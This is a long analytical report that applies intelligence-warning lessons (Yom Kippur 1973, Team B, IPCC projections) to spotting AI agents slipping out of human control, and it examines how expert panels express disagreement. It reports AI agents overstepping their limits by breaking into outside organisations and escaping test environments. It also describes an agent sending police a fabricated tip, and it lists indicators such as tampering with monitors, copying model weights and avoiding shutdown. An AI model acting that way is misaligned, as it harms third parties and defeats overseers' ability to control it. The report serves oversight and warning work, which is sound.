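In April 1973 Libyan Mirage jets and Iraqi Hunters arrived in Egypt, which met the first condition, according to *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*. Reports then indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparing the army for war. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, disagreed, and Egypt did not attack.

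On the usual account, the costly false alarm of May 1973 made Israel's leaders reluctant to mobilise again in October. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* disputes part of this account, arguing that Israel called up reservists that spring for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem and that the army's other measures were for the medium and long run. If so, the alert cost less than people later assumed. But Elazar, the chief of staff, complained that being wrong in May had weakened his position, so the false alarm affected at least one of the people who had to decide.

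The signs in the autumn were stronger. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that King Hussein of Jordan had secretly met Israeli officials in May and August without giving a warning. On 25 September he returned and told them Syrian forces were in position to attack. On 1 October the Egyptian army began an exercise, which gave analysts a harmless explanation for the troops gathering along the Suez Canal.

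On 5 October Israeli military intelligence circulated a long list of Egyptian and Syrian preparations. Five of its six senior analysts on the two countries thought war certain or highly likely. Israel's leaders did not know the analysts' views, because they received a single agreed estimate that war was unlikely. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) credits Elazar with a clear approach to risk, because he put the regular army on high alert that day and reinforced the front. But Israel depended on its reservists, and the government did not order a large call-up until the morning the war began.

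Leaders also misread a lack of warnings. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) describes devices that let Israel listen to Egyptian telephone calls and to conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. Dayan and the prime minister, Golda Meir, were certain that the devices would alert them to an attack, but did not know that they were switched off. Egypt had obtained one a few months earlier, so officials had restricted the use of the rest, and only Zeira could authorise switching them on.

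Finally, the Conception was about a different war from the one Egypt planned. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) explains that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had realised he could not retake the whole Sinai Peninsula and had settled for a limited goal within his army's reach. An army that plans only to cross a canal and hold some ground needs long-range aircraft less, so Israel was waiting for a step that Egypt could skip. Abandoning the theory would have been awkward for many people because, as Small Wars Journal points out, analysts build careers on such a theory, politicians endorse it in public and commanders organise their forces around it.

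### When an alarm justifies a response

How much an indicator should worry anyone depends on how often it also appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose that 2 per cent of months are dangerous, and that an indicator appears in 60 per cent of dangerous months and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of danger once the indicator has appeared:

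(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.012 / 0.110 ≈ 11 per cent

In 1,000 months, the indicator would appear in 12 dangerous months and 98 harmless ones. About nine alarms in ten would be false.

Leaders may still be right to respond every time. Let C be the cost of a needless response, L the cost of a miss and p the probability of danger. Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of pL, and responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Responding is cheaper when:

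p > C / (C + L)

If L is twenty times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so an 11 per cent chance of danger justifies a response. The table compares three policies over 1,000 months.

| Policy | Needless responses | Missed dangers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 20 | 400C |
| Respond when the indicator appears | 98 | 8 | 258C |
| Respond every month | 980 | 0 | 980C |

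These results depend on the assumptions that the response always works and that its harm counts only when it was needless. They also depend on leaders knowing the probabilities, having only two options and being able to compare the harm from a needless response with the harm from a missed warning on one scale. The last assumption is that a false alarm leaves leaders just as willing to respond to the next one.

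Relaxing the first assumption can reverse the decision. If a response costs C every time but prevents only a share e of the loss, the threshold becomes C/(eL). With L still at twenty times C and e at 0.4, leaders should respond only when the probability of the loss exceeds 12.5 per cent, so the same alarm would no longer justify acting. A warning that comes too late to prevent all the harm therefore has to be more certain to justify the same response.

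The assumption about false alarms is the one that may have failed in Israel. Suppose that after May, a commander decided that the indicator appears in 30 per cent of harmless months rather than 10. The next time it appeared, he would put the danger at 4 per cent and do nothing. But one false alarm is a poor reason to change the figure so much, because an indicator that is wrong nine times in ten will probably be wrong the first time.

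The same rule shows how much harm the switched-off devices could do. Suppose the visible preparations had persuaded a minister that war was 30 per cent likely, and that working devices would detect 90 per cent of real preparations and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless cases. A minister who wrongly believed the devices were on would take their silence as evidence against war and lower the estimate to about 4 per cent, which is below the threshold, when it should have stayed at 30 per cent.

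Several indicators can be much stronger evidence than one. In the first example, a second indicator with the same rates would raise the probability from 11 to 42 per cent if it appeared independently of the first. A second report of the same troop movement would add very little, because it would not be independent.

### A list for agents beyond human control

AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, and each would need its own list of warning indicators. Developers and governments have already published many of the items for the scenario in which AI agents act beyond human control.

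In September 2025 about 80 people from government, research and industry met in the US Capitol to discuss, among other things, what might warn of an AI catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which presents their ideas, proposes defining advanced AI by what a system can do, such as automating much of research and development, working independently over long periods, or contributing meaningfully to military decisions. Officials would then look for observable signs of progress toward each capability. Participants thought academic benchmarks unsuitable for this. For example, a high score on a law school admission test does not show how long a system can act without supervision.

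Developers' safety frameworks contain more exact thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In AI research, one sign of the Critical level is a generation of model improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of the same year set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

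Both companies attached stricter safeguards to their thresholds, whereas Grabo's lists left the response to whoever received the warning. But a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

Capability thresholds describe what a model could do. To cover what agents actually do, the US agencies CAISSI, CISA and the National Security Agency published guidance on 16 October 2026 that defines an "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI). The Vanguard USA reports that this means an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the operator's means of overseeing them.

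National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders as examples. The agencies also defined a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An event does not count if an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions. This exclusion suits the present scenario because it keeps attacks out of the count of agents' own departures.

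The table combines these sources. Its ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has measured how well any of the indicators works.

| Indicator | Published basis | Observability | Lead time | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model can work alone for days | Federation of American Scientists | High while tests last | Months or longer | High: customers want this too |
| A model can break into many well-defended systems | OpenAI's Critical level | High for testers | Months | High: ability is not conduct |
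| AI can do a junior researcher's whole job | Anthropic's 2025 policy | Medium: mostly inside the company | Months | Medium |
| An agent takes significant uninstructed action | October guidance | Medium: logs and victims | Days to months | Medium: the test setup may be at fault |
| An agent tampers with monitoring | October guidance | Low: success leaves little trace | Days | Low |
| An agent copies its model or runs it unmonitored | October guidance | Medium if the developer logs traffic | Hours | Low |
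| Agents avoid shutdown | Federation of American Scientists | High once it happens | Almost none | Low |

The clear indicators of an AI catastrophe come later than the ambiguous ones. Intelligence agencies had the same problem when watching for war. Early preparations, such as a programme to build submarines, revealed so little about whether war was coming that agencies dropped some of them from their lists of indicators. AI assessors can't easily drop the early indicators, because they may have only hours to act once the later ones appear.

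Some businesses that monitor their competitors score indicators in a similar way. Proactive Worldwide (2019), a consultancy, rates each indicator from 1 to 5 for diagnosticity (how well it separates one explanation from another), observability and timeliness. In its example, one indicator scores 3, 5 and 3, and another scores 5, 1 and 5. Adding the scores would be a mistake, because both indicators total 11 even though only a few insiders could ever observe the second.

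Tampering with monitors is an indicator of the second kind, and a developer has to make it observable. The agencies recommend planting decoys that raise an alarm when an agent accesses something it should not, testing the monitors by attacking them, and having shutdown policies for when monitors fail. If Israel had followed such a policy in 1973, switching off the listening devices would itself have been a reason for concern.

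### The incidents of 2026 in order

Developers' agents gave plenty of indications in 2026. The table lists some of them by the date when they happened, as Grabo advised.

| Date | Event | Discovery or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| May | Google's Gemini committed a breach | Google confirmed it about four months later |
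| 18 June | An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI told Australia 84 days later |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI recognised its agents on 20 July |
| 18 July | A Claude model sent police in Philadelphia a fabricated tip | Nobody detected it for 72 days |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | OpenAI reported it by 25 September |

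The source for the long delays is *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a security company executive. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's July disclosure, and the Press Trust of India reported the September incident.

The Hugging Face attack was the first of these events to be disclosed, but agents from three companies had already committed breaches by then. The public could not treat those breaches as a warning because it had not heard of them.

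TechRadar counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. An executive whose company sells protection against such attacks puts the true number at more than 80. Neither figure can serve as a baseline without the number of comparable runs. Developers also searched their records harder after July, which may explain some of the apparent increase. Similarly, some of the apparent increase in activity at Iraq's suspected weapons sites came from satellites photographing them more often.

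### Signals that changed a decision

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After its own incidents, Anthropic halted cyber tests with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

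A capability threshold changed the terms of a release but did not prevent it. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later it began giving selected customers access, while limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in February, only about seven months before it confirmed the Critical rating.

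After the agent queried the outside chatbot on 20 September, in what looks like the smallest of the incidents, OpenAI stopped that training run. It then announced the broadest of the pauses, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked this wider pause to the news that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, so it is not certain which event prompted it.

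Grabo described how a recent failure makes people more receptive to the next sign. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, officials who had dismissed the evidence for it feared that the Soviet Union would invade Romania, although there was almost no sign of troops massing on the Romanian border. OpenAI may have been similarly nervous in September, but it had better evidence. A small escape is more worrying after a company has tightened its controls than before, because it shows that the new controls have a gap.

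OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This decision comes closest of any that year to what Grabo taught, because the company saw the indicator in a test and acted before releasing the model.

### Signals that people explained away

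Anthropic mainly blamed faulty test setups and procedures for its incidents. A misunderstanding with a partner left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. This reasonably explains the attacks themselves, since a model that attacks a real company because its instructions describe the company as simulated is arguably doing what its operator asked. But it does not explain why incidents going back to April came to light only in July.

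Security specialists interpreted the Hugging Face attack similarly. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, the consultant Jen Waltz said that AI "didn't invent a new class of attack". Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, said that the isolated test environment had a hole in it and that nobody seemed to be monitoring the system. Both were right about how the agents got out, and their advice to tighten access controls and monitoring is sound.

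A hole in the barrier explains the route the agents took, but not why hundreds of them used it to attack another company, which matters more for this scenario. Grabo's rule was to keep an anomaly on file until there was a really satisfactory alternative explanation, and a partial one is not enough. OpenAI had made the mistake of accepting a partial explanation in 2024, when it judged the o1 model's unexpected way around a broken test to be harmless.

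### Tests that every model passes

An indicator stops being useful once every new model triggers it. If it appears in all dangerous cases and all harmless ones, then by Bayes' rule, observing it leaves a 2 per cent prior probability of danger at 2 per cent.

Anthropic reached this point with its threshold for automating a researcher's work. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of the automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. They may have been right, but Anthropic had replaced a measurement with the opinions of its own employees.

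METR has a similar problem measuring task horizons. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. Testers can write harder tasks, but they have no baseline until they have also run older models on them.

### Hours of notice

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, so a system that waits for a committee to meet would not have helped.

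Developers can decide in advance what each indicator should trigger, and choose less disruptive responses for weak evidence. If automatically stopping one run causes a thousandth of the loss it might prevent, the developer should stop it whenever the probability of that loss exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Halting all training causes a much larger loss, so it needs better evidence. The October guidance includes mechanisms to block or terminate agents rapidly, which would make it possible to stop a single run automatically.

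### No catastrophe to calibrate on

Analysts could refine their indicator lists after every crisis, and Grabo wrote that the invasion of Czechoslovakia led to several improvements. She found that crises that faded away were less useful, because nobody could be sure which preparations had been for a real attack. AI assessors have only cases of this second kind. They can estimate how often an indicator appears in months without a catastrophe, but not how often it precedes one.

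This gap is less damaging than it looks. In the worked example, the indicator appeared in 60 per cent of dangerous months, but any figure above about 25 per cent would lead to the same decision. The prior probability of danger is a bigger problem because experts disagree about it so widely. If it is 0.5 per cent, the alarm raises it to only 3 per cent and leaders should not respond, whereas a prior of 10 per cent rises to 40 per cent.

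Control incidents and near-misses can supply some of the missing figures. The guidance calls for companies to report these events to the government voluntarily. With enough cases, assessors could estimate, for example, how often an agent that leaves its task also tampers with its monitor, but they would still have to guess how often the last step follows.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

US agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022 and identified the likely timing, but governments imposed the most consequential sanctions only after the invasion began. An essay in The Cipher Brief, by a former intelligence officer who now works for a large company, calls this pattern the "Warning Paradox" and gives three causes: leaders suffer more personally for acting needlessly than for failing to act, many leaders are poor at using probabilities, and nobody is responsible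 for turning a warning into a decision.

The threshold formula shows how much the first cause could matter. Suppose that an official bears the whole cost of a needless response but only a tenth of the loss from a miss, because predecessors and colleagues share the blame. If L is twenty times C, the right threshold for the country is about 5 per cent, but the official's personal threshold is C/(C + 2C), or 33 per cent. The official would therefore wait after an 11 per cent warning, even if they understood it perfectly.

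The essay recommends giving a named person the job of turning warnings into action. Ikani notes that the United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning from 1978 to 2011. That official could warn but could not order a response. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that decision-makers may be surprised despite a warning if it came too early.

The developer of a frontier AI system usually sees the warning indicators first and also decides how to respond. A pause would lose it revenue and time, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so it will tend to set its threshold for pausing too high. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause in 2026, after incidents that had already brought them bad publicity and official scrutiny. Under the October guidance, the companies make the decision themselves and should start or resume a training run only if their senior leaders are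 satisfied with the level of risk.

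## What agreement among experts does to an assessment

A government that does not want to rely on a developer's own view of a risk often asks a panel of experts to agree on a written assessment. Discussion can correct individual experts' mistakes, but the need to agree also changes what readers learn.

### Wording that everyone can accept

In 1951 the US agencies agreed that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent later asked the colleagues who had approved the estimate what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Because they had all approved the same phrase, readers could not tell that they disagreed about the probability.

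A group can record a minority's view in a footnote or a separate dissent, as happened when the State Department's analysts disagreed with other agencies about Iraq's nuclear programme, but most people quote the main text.

Experts can also reach agreement by widening a range until it covers everyone's estimate. Suppose five experts expect some development in 2028, 2030, 2033, 2040 and 2060. All five can sign a statement that it will happen between 2028 and 2060. The statement will probably be true, but it omits that four of the five expect the development by 2040.

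### Team B

One remedy is to give the same evidence to a rival team. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that US agencies had underestimated Soviet missile deployments for much of the 1960s, after overestimating them earlier. President Ford's board of outside intelligence advisers wanted a competing assessment. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

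Three outside teams saw the agencies' secret evidence. Two studied technical questions about missile accuracy and air defence. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Its report acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

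Team B accused the agencies of mirror-imaging. Analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders, like American ones, mainly wanted to deter an attack, whereas Team B thought the Soviets wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It was reasonable to question the analysts' assumption, given what had happened over Cuba. But Team B replaced it with an assumption of its own, and some of its forecasts were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the arms control specialist Anne Cahn gives the actual number as 235. The CIA later concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had stopped growing at about the time Team B was warning of an intense build-up.

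In 1978 a Senate committee found that Team B had represented only one segment of expert opinion. Nobody had set up a Team C to argue that the agencies were too pessimistic. A reader who averaged the two assessments would therefore have ended up more alarmed than the agencies, regardless of the evidence. A rival team on AI would have the same defect if all its members feared a loss of control, or if all of them thought such fears were hype.

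### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the most elaborate attempt to produce an agreed text on advanced AI. It goes back to a mandate from the governments at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how they produced the second edition:

1. A team of more than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text. None of the listed writers works for a frontier developer.
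2. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts.
3. Three groups commented on the combined draft: an advisory panel of people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
4. The writers decided which comments to accept.

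Governments influence the text through their nominees, who give only technical feedback, but cannot veto it. The nominating countries named in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

Under the procedures in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, the writers should work towards consensus and explain disagreements, and dissenting views can be noted. The writers are not allowed to recommend specific policies. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. The disclaimer makes it easier to contribute but harder to hold anyone responsible for a forecast.

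The writers also disagree strongly among themselves. They include Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could rapidly accelerate its own development.

### From plateau to rapid acceleration

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically". They found "little expert consensus" on which was most likely. They illustrated this range with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

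| Progress | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Passenger aircraft speeds after 1960 |
| Slows | Useful assistants that struggle to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Do many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

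The writers called all four plausible and gave none of them a probability, so it is hard to think of an event by 2030 that would prove them wrong.

The writers had good reasons to be careful. Experts do disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research, and an honest report to ministers has to include that. The writers also explained what each scenario depends on, and made a checkable forecast that AI systems would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the trend in task length continued.

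But some of their evidence favours particular scenarios. Their summary gives energy shortages as an example of what might cause a plateau. Later they conclude that energy will probably not stop the growth of computing power before 2030, and that chip production is unlikely to stop it either if investment continues. If so, a plateau would have to come from something else, such as falling investment or the limits of current methods, and the summary could have included this.

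They also had probabilities for something close to the fourth scenario. In a pilot study, forecasters had estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. These figures are rough, but a minister can learn from them that neither group thought such an acceleration likely or dismissed it, whereas the word "plausible" could mean anything from 5 to 95 per cent.

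The uncertainty is therefore real, but the writers still avoided a judgement they could have made. Two of them, Maksym Andriushchenko and Lucia Velasco, had been more specific in a December 2025 paper with Negele and others, which put a plausible window for human-level AI at 2030 to 2040, "or potentially earlier". That window is also wide and answers a slightly different question, but the group committed to a range. This may have been easier for 11 people than in a process involving more than 100 experts and 30 governments.

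### Forty members and 22 signatures

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region of the world, serve for three years and are independent of governments and companies, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. The panel's job is to document scientific consensus and disagreements without prescribing policy, as the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* explains.

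The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) represents a "broad consensus", and members do not have to endorse every point. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, in Tech Policy Press, objects that this smooths over disagreements the panel was supposed to document. The objection is fair, because a general disclaimer tells readers that members disagree but not what they disagree about. Some of what the members agreed on is still clear, including the report's central warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

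*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, who had more freedom because no government had nominated them. They include Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. 최 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망* that they released the paper on 28 September through a programme on AI science and policy at Cambridge. An intelligence explosion here means that AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less.

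The authors judge that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. Unlike the other two groups, they recommend policies, including compulsory reporting by developers and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow. But the people willing to sign such a paper are not a representative sample of expert opinion. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, took no part.

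The paper gives no overall probability of an intelligence explosion. It says that even full automation of AI research within a few years "should be taken seriously". Four months earlier, in *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) had put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. His co-authors on the paper may not have shared that estimate, but readers cannot tell whether they thought it too high or too low.

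Some of the uncertainty appears only in the notes. Much of the argument depends on r, the return on research effort. If AI systems do all the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. In the main text, the authors cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research and call the uncertainty substantial. They calculate that at about these values, and with no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times faster after roughly 17 months. The 90 per cent ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 are in an endnote. Two of the three include values below 1, at which no explosion would happen.

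Pachocki and Clark can see evidence inside their companies that most experts cannot, but the paper's company figures come from documents the companies had already published. The insiders signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so they did not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to anything. The recommendations are for governments and do not include a voluntary slowdown by developers.

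Agreement between the three groups is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a minister who counts three separate warnings may be hearing from some of the same people more than once. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the September paper, and five of the paper's other signatories had worked on the safety report.

### The climate panel's record

People often compare the UN's AI panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025). The IPCC has published assessments since 1990, so some of its projections can be checked. Governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which gives them more control than they have over the AI safety report.

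*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared projections with later observations and concluded that climate scientists tended to err on the side of "least drama". It attributed this tendency to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism. Scientists expect harsher criticism for a dramatic claim than for a mild one, so they demand more evidence for the dramatic one.

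In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The projection left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not understand it well enough to agree on a number. The IPCC stated the omission, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the upper limit. In 2013, when the panel could include more of the effect, its range became 26 to 82 centimetres. Leaving out what scientists could not agree on had made the earlier range too narrow, whereas the AI safety report included every disputed possibility.

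The idea of a general bias towards caution is open to several objections. Brysse and colleagues themselves found that some projections, such as those of average temperature, had done well. The IPCC has also overestimated change. In 1990 it projected warming of about 0.3 degrees per decade, faster than what followed, and in 2007 it wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Sea-level projections may have been too low because scientists lacked a good model of ice, rather than because they were cautious. And a few well-known underestimates are a poor sample of the panel's projections.

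It is also unclear whether the bias would make assessments of AI too mild or too alarming. A climate scientist who predicts disaster risks losing colleagues' respect, but an AI researcher who does so may find a large audience and plenty of funding. The pressure towards mild claims probably exists in a panel that needs 40 people to agree, but is probably much weaker in a paper whose authors chose one another.

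### Averaging 1 per cent and 30 per cent

Replacing agreed words with an average does not solve the problem. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 30 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 15.5 per cent. Some forecasters prefer to convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and take the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product:

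√(0.01/0.99 × 0.30/0.70) ≈ 0.066

Odds of 0.066 correspond to a probability of 0.066/1.066, or about 6 per cent.

The arithmetic mean suits a reader who thinks one of the two experts is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to confident answers. If the first expert had said 0.1 per cent instead of 1, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 2 per cent.

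The choice can determine policy. A precaution that costs 10 million dollars and would certainly prevent a loss of 100 million is worth buying if the probability of that loss is 15.5 per cent, but not if it is 6 per cent.

Neither average shows that the experts disagree, so a reader given only an average would not see the reason for paying to investigate further. If both experts had said 15.5 per cent, the government should simply buy the precaution. With one at 1 per cent and the other at 30, it should consider finding out who is right. If the two are equally likely to be right and an investigation could settle the question, the government would spend 10 million on the precaution half the time and accept an expected loss of 1 million the other half. The average cost is 5.5 million, compared with 10 million for buying the precaution now, so the investigation is worth up to 4.5 million.

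### Ways of showing disagreement

Named dissents let readers consider a dissenter's record and interests, but dissenting by name takes courage for an expert nominated by their own government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a separate advisory council should be able to add dissenting footnotes to the UN report. It also suggested letting the council change the wording by a two-thirds majority, to win political support. The footnotes are a good idea, but the council could use the power to amend to remove an unwelcome finding.

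Experts can state probabilities without attaching their names. The 30 or so people who wrote the safety report could each have divided 100 per cent among the four scenarios, and the report could have included all the answers. The rule against policy recommendations would not have prevented this, because a probability is not a recommendation. The scenarios would have needed sharper boundaries, since people could argue in 2030 about whether progress had "slowed" or "continued".

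Forecasts that give probabilities can be scored. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each scenario's probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the scenario happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 5, 20, 45 and 30 per cent to the four scenarios in order would score 0.44 if progress continued and 1.24 if it stalled. Someone who gave each scenario 25 per cent would score 0.75 whatever happened. A writer who says only that all four are plausible gets no score, and so cannot build a track record.

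Accuracy scores help little in judging the gravest forecasts. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps as high as 50 per cent without significant further precautions. If no takeover happens, that will not prove Paul Christiano wrong, and if one does, a score for his forecast will come too late to be useful. A good record of forecasting test scores or release dates is some evidence of sound judgement, but only weak evidence that someone can forecast a different kind of event.

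In structured disagreement, opposed experts look for the evidence that would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group changed its estimate much after long discussion. The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow the gap. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

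This result was useful even though nobody changed their mind. It means that a government cannot count on evidence from the next few years to settle the argument, and may have to decide while experts still disagree. Team B and the agencies had also argued from opposed positions, but their task was to produce rival assessments, not to find an observation that would show which was right.

### In defence of consensus

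A consensus report can carry an authority that a paper by 22 like-minded people lacks. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the nominees who advise on the report also promote its findings in their own countries. A minister will find it awkward to dismiss a text that the government's own nominee helped to review. At the launch of the UN report, António Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). That is true, but governments often ignore good reports, so his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was too optimistic when he called the findings "impossible to set aside" in a United Nations announcement.

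Agreement also protects readers from eccentric views. If nine experts put a risk at 5 per cent and a tenth puts it at 90, the mean is 13.5 per cent, which nine of the ten think is far too high. A panel that has to agree will probably stay near 5 per cent. But the outlier is sometimes right, as John McCone was about the missiles in Cuba.

A panel can give governments both an agreed text and a record of disagreement by agreeing on the evidence and printing its members' separate probabilities beside it. The UN panel's mandate already requires it to document disagreements, and its next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027.

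## Whether intelligence agencies should assess frontier AI

US intelligence agencies record dissents and define their terms for probability, and both habits would improve most assessments of AI. In 2026 the US government gave the agencies much of the work of judging frontier models, so they now assess American companies whose products they also want to use.

### What the agencies already publish

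The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the US agencies, publishes an Annual Threat Assessment. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the March 2026 edition treated AI far more prominently than the previous two. It called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and named China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States. It mostly discussed how AI strengthens states and armed groups, for example by helping armies choose targets. Its warning about autonomous systems concerned their use in war. Over the following months, agents that were neither weapons nor sent by any state escaped from Anthropic's and OpenAI's test environments.

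Defense One found no meaningful mention in the assessment of disinformation or election interference, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in 2024. The Trump administration had since dismantled government efforts against disinformation, while European officials still described it as a serious threat. The omission suited the White House, but it does not prove political pressure, since every assessment leaves things out.

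The agencies also depend on developers for evidence. At the hearing on the assessment, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, described an extortion operation in August 2025 that had used "an AI tool" against governments, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. Her description closely matches a case that Anthropic published that month, after it caught a criminal using its Claude model to steal data. The agencies may have had evidence of their own, but a senator could easily have mistaken the company's finding for an independent one.

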